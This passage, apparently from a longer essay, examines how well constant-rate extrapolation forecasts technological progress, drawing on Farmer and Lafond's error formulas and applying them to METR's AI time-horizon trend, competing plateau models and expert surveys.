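Developers can compare methods by replacing one part of a program and keeping the rest. This was possible with Stockfish because it kept its hand-written evaluation for some years after the switch to a neural network. The network's advantage was just over 80 points in the first tests of 2020. By the time the developers removed the old evaluation in 2023, it was about 250 points, according to project documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, a forum post. The network was clearly improving, but by then it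 had received most of the developers' attention. We can't tell from these figures how good the hand-written evaluation would have become with the same effort as before, and the same uncertainty applies to any AI method that researchers have largely abandoned.

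## How well a constant rate forecasts

Every forecast from k assumes that the future rate will equal the past one. To find out how far such forecasts usually miss, Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, made thousands of forecasts of the costs of 53 technologies, each using only data from before the forecast date, and compared them with the actual costs. They also derived a formula for the expected error.

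### Progress as a random walk

A straight line fitted to a chart treats every departure from it as temporary. If solar panels are unusually expensive one year, the line still predicts that their price will soon be back on trend. Farmer and Lafond use a random walk with drift instead, in which a setback is permanent:

ln q(t + 1) = ln q(t) + k + noise

Log performance rises by k each year, plus or minus a random amount with standard deviation s. Each year starts where the last one ended, so a forecast starts from the latest figure instead of the fitted line. The estimate of k is the average yearly change, which depends only on the first and last figures in the record. The data are unit costs, so q here is one divided by cost.

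Such a forecast can go wrong because random shocks pile up, and because the estimate of k is itself slightly off. If k comes from m yearly changes and the forecast looks τ years ahead, then

expected squared error = s² × (τ + τ²/m)

with the error measured in ln q. The τ comes from the shocks and the τ²/m from the error in k. The two are equal when the forecast looks as far ahead as the record goes back. Beyond that point, most of the error comes from k.

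Take a record of seven years, about as long as METR's series of AI time horizons, a forecast of five years and yearly noise of 0.3:

τ + τ²/m = 5 + 25/7 = 8.57

typical error = 0.3 × √8.57 = 0.88

Since exp(0.88) is 2.4, the outcome will be within a factor of 2.4 of the forecast about two times in three.

In practice the errors are larger, because a good year tends to follow another good year. Farmer and Lafond allow for this with a number θ, the share of one year's shock that carries over into the next:

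expected squared error = s² × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

With their preferred θ of 0.63, the factor in the example rises from 2.4 to 3.1. If s must also be estimated from the same seven yearly changes, the squared error is multiplied by (m − 1)/(m − 3), or 1.5, and the factor rises to 4. The formula is only approximate for such short records.

### Six thousand forecasts of the past

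For each technology, Farmer and Lafond used every stretch of five yearly changes to forecast the cost in each later year on record, up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts. Forecasts based on longer records, up to the 16 years tested, had smaller errors, as expected if each technology's k is fairly stable. At long horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

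Nagy and colleagues tested Moore's law against Wright's law on nearly the same data that Farmer and Lafond used, but treated departures from the trend as temporary. According to Farmer and Lafond, this made their short-term forecasts less accurate on average and left them without a sound way to combine forecast errors from different time horizons.

The value of θ is a weak point. Without any carry-over between years, the formula predicts only about half the squared error that Farmer and Lafond observed, so they chose θ = 0.63 to close the gap. When they estimated θ from the cost series, the average was only 0.25, and a statistical test rejected that value. So 0.63 may well be making up for something else, such as occasional changes in k. The bands it gives are still realistic for technologies like those in the sample, but there is less reason to trust them for others.

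Most technologies in the sample also differ a good deal from AI. Of the 53, 39 are chemicals or metals, and only five improved faster than 0.3 a year: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over their whole record, including nuclear power, whose cost rose by 0.13 a year. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop, so real forecasts would have had somewhat larger errors.

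Technologies that improve faster are also less predictable. Across the sample, s is roughly 0.02 + 0.76k, so a technology with k = 0.1 has yearly noise of about 0.1 and one with k = 0.5 has about 0.4. Farmer and Lafond know of no prior reason to expect this. They suggest that investors may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations.

### The odds of overtaking

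The crossover formula gives a single date at which a faster-improving technology catches up. With an error formula for each technology, Farmer and Lafond can give a probability for every date:

P(new is ahead after τ years) = Φ([τ × (k_new − k_old) − ln(q_old/q_new)] / σ)

The expression in square brackets is the newcomer's expected lead, and σ is the typical error in that lead. Φ converts the ratio into a probability using the normal distribution. If the two technologies fluctuate independently, σ² is the sum of their expected squared errors.

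Their example compares solar panels with an imaginary competitor that costs a third as much and does not get cheaper on average. With k = 0.10 for solar, the two prices are expected to cross after ln(3)/0.10, or 11 years. If the competitor's price fluctuates as much as solar's (s = 0.15) and both estimates rest on 33 years of data, the formula gives solar an 18% chance of being cheaper after five years, 50% after 11 and 71% after 20. With more noise, this probability would rise more slowly but still reach 50% after 11 years.

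A technology therefore has only a 50% chance of being ahead of its competitor on the predicted crossover date. In this example, the probability later levels off near 98%, because 33 years of data leave a small chance that solar isn't really improving faster than its competitor.

The same method gives a 5% chance that solar panels will cost more in 2030 than they did in 2013. This forecast is cautious for a technology whose price fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, because the price fell erratically.

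### How an error in k compounds

An error of δ in k multiplies a forecast τ years ahead by exp(δτ). An error of 0.1 changes a one-year forecast by only about 10%, but it changes a ten-year forecast by a factor of 2.7.

For patent-based rates the errors are much larger. They scatter around the measured rates with a standard deviation of about 0.6 in ln k. An estimate of 0.5 is therefore compatible, at one standard deviation, with anything from 0.27 to 0.91:

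| Years ahead | Growth if k = 0.27 | Growth if k = 0.50 | Growth if k = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |
| 5 | 3.9 times | 12 times | 95 times |
| 10 | 16 times | 150 times | 9,000 times |

At two standard deviations, the forecast improvement over ten years ranges from about 4.5 times to 16 million times, which is too wide for planning budgets or research. The patent-based rate may still help distinguish slow-improving technologies from fast-improving ones, since a factor-of-two error in k matters less for that purpose.

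Even a short performance record would give an estimate of k about as precise as the one from patents. If k is 0.5, the yearly noise is 0.4 by Farmer and Lafond's relation, and four yearly changes are enough to estimate k to within about 0.26. There is therefore little reason to estimate k from patents for a technology whose performance has been measured consistently for five years.

### S-curves, steps and breaks

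All of this assumes that k stays constant. Many studies of innovation describe an S-curve instead, but Singh and colleagues reply that these studies mostly follow components or product generations over short periods. Clayton Christensen, who helped popularise the S-curve, noted in 1992 that the flattening he saw in individual components was specific to particular firms. In 1995 Rebecca Henderson found that the apparent plateau in optical photolithography, the printing of circuits with light, had not lasted.

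The reply is fair for domains observed over many decades, but it doesn't help much with a ten-year forecast. If a plateau lasts eight years and a new product generation then restores the old rate, the domain's long-run k may look much the same even though the forecast was wrong for most of the decade. In Farmer and Lafond's random-walk model, a technology that has fallen behind its trend is expected to stay behind, because nothing pulls performance back to the old line. Singh and colleagues describe the result as a random walk around an exponential, which could wrongly suggest such a pull.

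Ashish Sood and co-authors proposed in 2012 that performance improves in steps, standing still for a time and then jumping. This fits the idea that one bottleneck component can hold back a whole design. Over a long record, many small steps are hard to distinguish from a noisy exponential. If the steps are few and large, though, the estimate of k depends mainly on whether the record happens to include one.

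A constant rate can forecast badly when the pace of improvement changes, as it did in genome sequencing. Triulzi and Magee list a rate of 0.293 for base pairs sequenced per dollar, based on seven data points between 1970 and 2004. In Farmer and Lafond's series, which starts in 2001 and covers 12 years, the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome falls at a rate of 0.84 a year. The earlier rate would have predicted a 34-fold improvement over those 12 years, but the actual improvement was about 24,000-fold.

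According to the error formula, an error this large should almost never happen. It is about five standard deviations for a technology with k = 0.293 and a 34-year record. However, the formula assumes yearly data, and this record has only seven points. The change did not show up in the patent data either. Triulzi and Magee's patent-based estimate for sequencing is only 0.124, although their patents run to 2015.

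A hospital planning for cheap sequencing in 2004 needed to know what a genome would cost, whichever domain the sequencing machine belonged to. A defender of constant rates could argue that the newer machines use a different body of knowledge and so belong to a new domain with its own k. That classification may be right, but it preserves the theory by making it less useful for forecasts like the hospital's.

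Rates can also rise gradually. Farmer and Lafond cite long-run studies of computing that found faster-than-exponential improvement, and suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for periods of up to about 50 years.

### Has AI improved at a constant rate?

METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, has one of the longest performance records in AI. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave doubling times for three overlapping periods. Later that year, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gave roughly four months.

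| Estimate | Doubling time | k | Growth in two years | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 1.29 | 13 times | 640 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 1.93 | 48 times | 16,000 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 2.84 | 300 times | 1.5 million times |
| Later readings | about 4 months | 2.08 | 64 times | 33,000 times |

A correction in March 2026 cut the horizons of recent systems by up to 20%, which would lower the rate since 2024 only slightly. The larger worry is that this rate is based on only two years of data, which can easily give a k that is too high. Later readings suggest that it was too high, but they are still well above the rate since 2019.

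For a five-year forecast, the choice of period used to estimate the rate matters more than random noise. In the worked example above, with seven years of data and noise of 0.3, the forecast was typically off by a factor of three to four. Switching from the rate since 2019 to a four-month doubling time changes the forecast by a factor of about 50. A margin of error calculated by assuming that one period's k will last doesn't include this difference.

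Other measures show a speed-up. Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each curve predicted data not used in the fit. Three of the four measures, including the time horizon and Epoch's own capabilities index, showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reports that the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The index has no well-defined k, but the ratio between its earlier and later slopes doesn't depend on the scale. These measures cover many of the same systems, though, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results.

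A constant k therefore describes AI progress since 2019 poorly. It may describe shorter periods fairly well, but that is much less useful because the forecaster has to guess when the next period will start.

### The same multiple can mean different gains

The horizon's k also depends on how the time a person needs for a task relates to the task's difficulty for AI. METR assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced this linear relation with a flexible curve and refitted the model to the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks.

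Nguyen and Fithian's flexible curve is close to a straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so for an AI system, a half-hour task in METR's collection is hardly harder than a two-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The flexible curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the straight line did, on all twelve measures that Nguyen and Fithian used. The improvement came largely from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

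They don't dispute the exponential trend, and they found that their estimates of each system's general ability, suitably rescaled, almost exactly reproduce the horizons calculated with a straight line. The flat stretch is unlikely to explain the speed-up, because the ability estimates show the same pattern. The match also suggests that METR's chart tracks a general ability score at least as closely as it tracks task length. If so, the minutes on its axis and the value of k are both partly a matter of convention.

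### The argument for a plateau

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the horizons of 15 leading systems from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, had already passed, on 6 June 2025. The sigmoid's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

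That comparison favours the sigmoid unfairly, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted the sigmoid to minimise errors in the horizon itself, while METR's line minimises errors in its logarithm. A curve that is off by a factor of two misses a four-minute horizon by minutes but a two-hour horizon by an hour or more. The latest systems therefore account for almost all of the squared error in the horizon itself, and the first five years of data hardly affect the fit. The sigmoid also has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues had too little data to test it on systems left out of the fit.

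Later measurements do not fit this curve. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point and has a horizon of about three and a half hours in METR's January 2026 figures, so the ceiling should be around seven hours at most. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

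Ge and colleagues' second model, which is harder to dismiss, treats the horizon as the product of two abilities, basic language modeling and reasoning, each with its own S-curve. In their fit, growth in the basic ability began to slow in November 2024, and growth in reasoning was due to slow in June 2026. They prove that a product of several S-curves, each starting after the last, grows roughly exponentially until the final one levels off, so in this model exponential growth lasts only as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving.

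Singh and colleagues believe something similar about technology in general: product generations level off while the domain keeps improving. The disagreement is over whether the next S-curve will arrive in time. It usually has, over many decades and across dozens of domains. But those records are of little use for predicting a gap of a few years in one field, and Ge and colleagues leave the question to people who know the technology. They write that their goal was to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

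Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* replies to the general form of the argument. It accepts that no process can grow forever and gives the airspeed record as an example of a technology that flattened out. But a forecaster needs to know when the curve will bend, and early data rarely show this. For example, Magee's S-curve for Moore's chips set the ceiling far too low.

A Bayesian reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four shapes to METR's results: a constant rate, a rising rate, a power law and a curve that levels off. All four fitted equally well, so the data can't show whether the rate is constant. With a constant rate, the horizon reaches 125 years of human work between mid-2031 and late 2033 (a 95% interval), but with a rising rate it could get there as early as mid-2028.

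### Running out of tasks

More data would normally help to distinguish these curves, but METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough. The longest take people about 30 hours, and METR considers measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The two-part model of Ge and colleagues matches METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, so the predictions diverge at about the point where the measurements become unreliable.

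Even below that limit, the collection has few tasks of some lengths. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from around the release of Claude Opus 4.5, points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so solving one or two more could raise a system's horizon considerably. A developer could also raise the horizon by training on similar problems in cybersecurity and machine learning.

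The human times are uncertain too. METR usually had about four people attempt a task and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate. Running an AI system on the same task many times also adds less information than it seems to, because the runs often all succeed or all fail. Nguyen and Fithian found this in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent.

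In a METR (2026) note on the method's limits, one of its main authors says that many people overstate the precision of the measurements, but still believes in the core results. According to the note, the horizon refers to the human labour a task would require, though it is commonly misread as how long an AI system can work on its own. The system may finish the task much sooner.

Longer tasks would extend the record but might not continue the same trend. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect difficulty to keep rising in a straight line beyond 30 hours. If the difficulty curve flattens again there, the horizon could rise sharply with little gain in ability, and if the curve steepens, the horizon could stall while ability kept rising steadily.

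### Extrapolation against experts

The usual alternative to extending a trend is to ask experts. Their record in energy is mixed at best. Farmer and Lafond report that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. Experts may share the same information, follow one another or have a stake in the answer, and their usual accuracy is hard to check.

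Some experts gave much narrower ranges for future solar panel costs than the random-walk model does, while others came close to it. Under the model, the chance of panels costing less than $0.30 per watt by 2030 is about 75%, and experts in one survey gave broadly similar estimates.

Extrapolation did worse when Farmer and Lafond applied it to the amount of solar energy produced. A simple trend had solar supplying 20% of the world's energy by 2027, while an optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency had solar panels supplying 16% of electricity in 2050. By 2024, solar supplied roughly 7% of the world's electricity and a smaller share of its total energy. The extrapolation was far too fast, although the agency's scenario now looks too slow. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential, and they gave no error estimate for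 this forecast. Their success in forecasting costs doesn't guarantee similar success with other quantities that are growing exponentially.

Expert forecasts about AI have been unstable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and people checked, describes two large surveys of AI researchers a year apart. Between the surveys, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Automation also has to be worth paying for, but the 69-year gap between the later survey's two dates is hard to explain by that alone. The wording of a question can shift the answers by a further 10 to 15 years.

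Trend extrapolation has at least produced a forecast that can already be checked. In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would have grown 2.4-fold over the next nine months, but according to METR's note, it grew about sixfold. The extrapolation was therefore too low by a factor of 2.5, and the experts' forecasts were also too low.

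One forecast over nine months is too little evidence to rank the two methods. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI forecasting still has too few resolved predictions to show how reliable any forecaster is. Farmer and Lafond had thousands of past forecasts, and they still recommend using both trends and expert judgement. For AI, a sensible forecaster would at least calculate k over several periods and ask experts what might change it, since the largest errors so far have come from changes in the rate.
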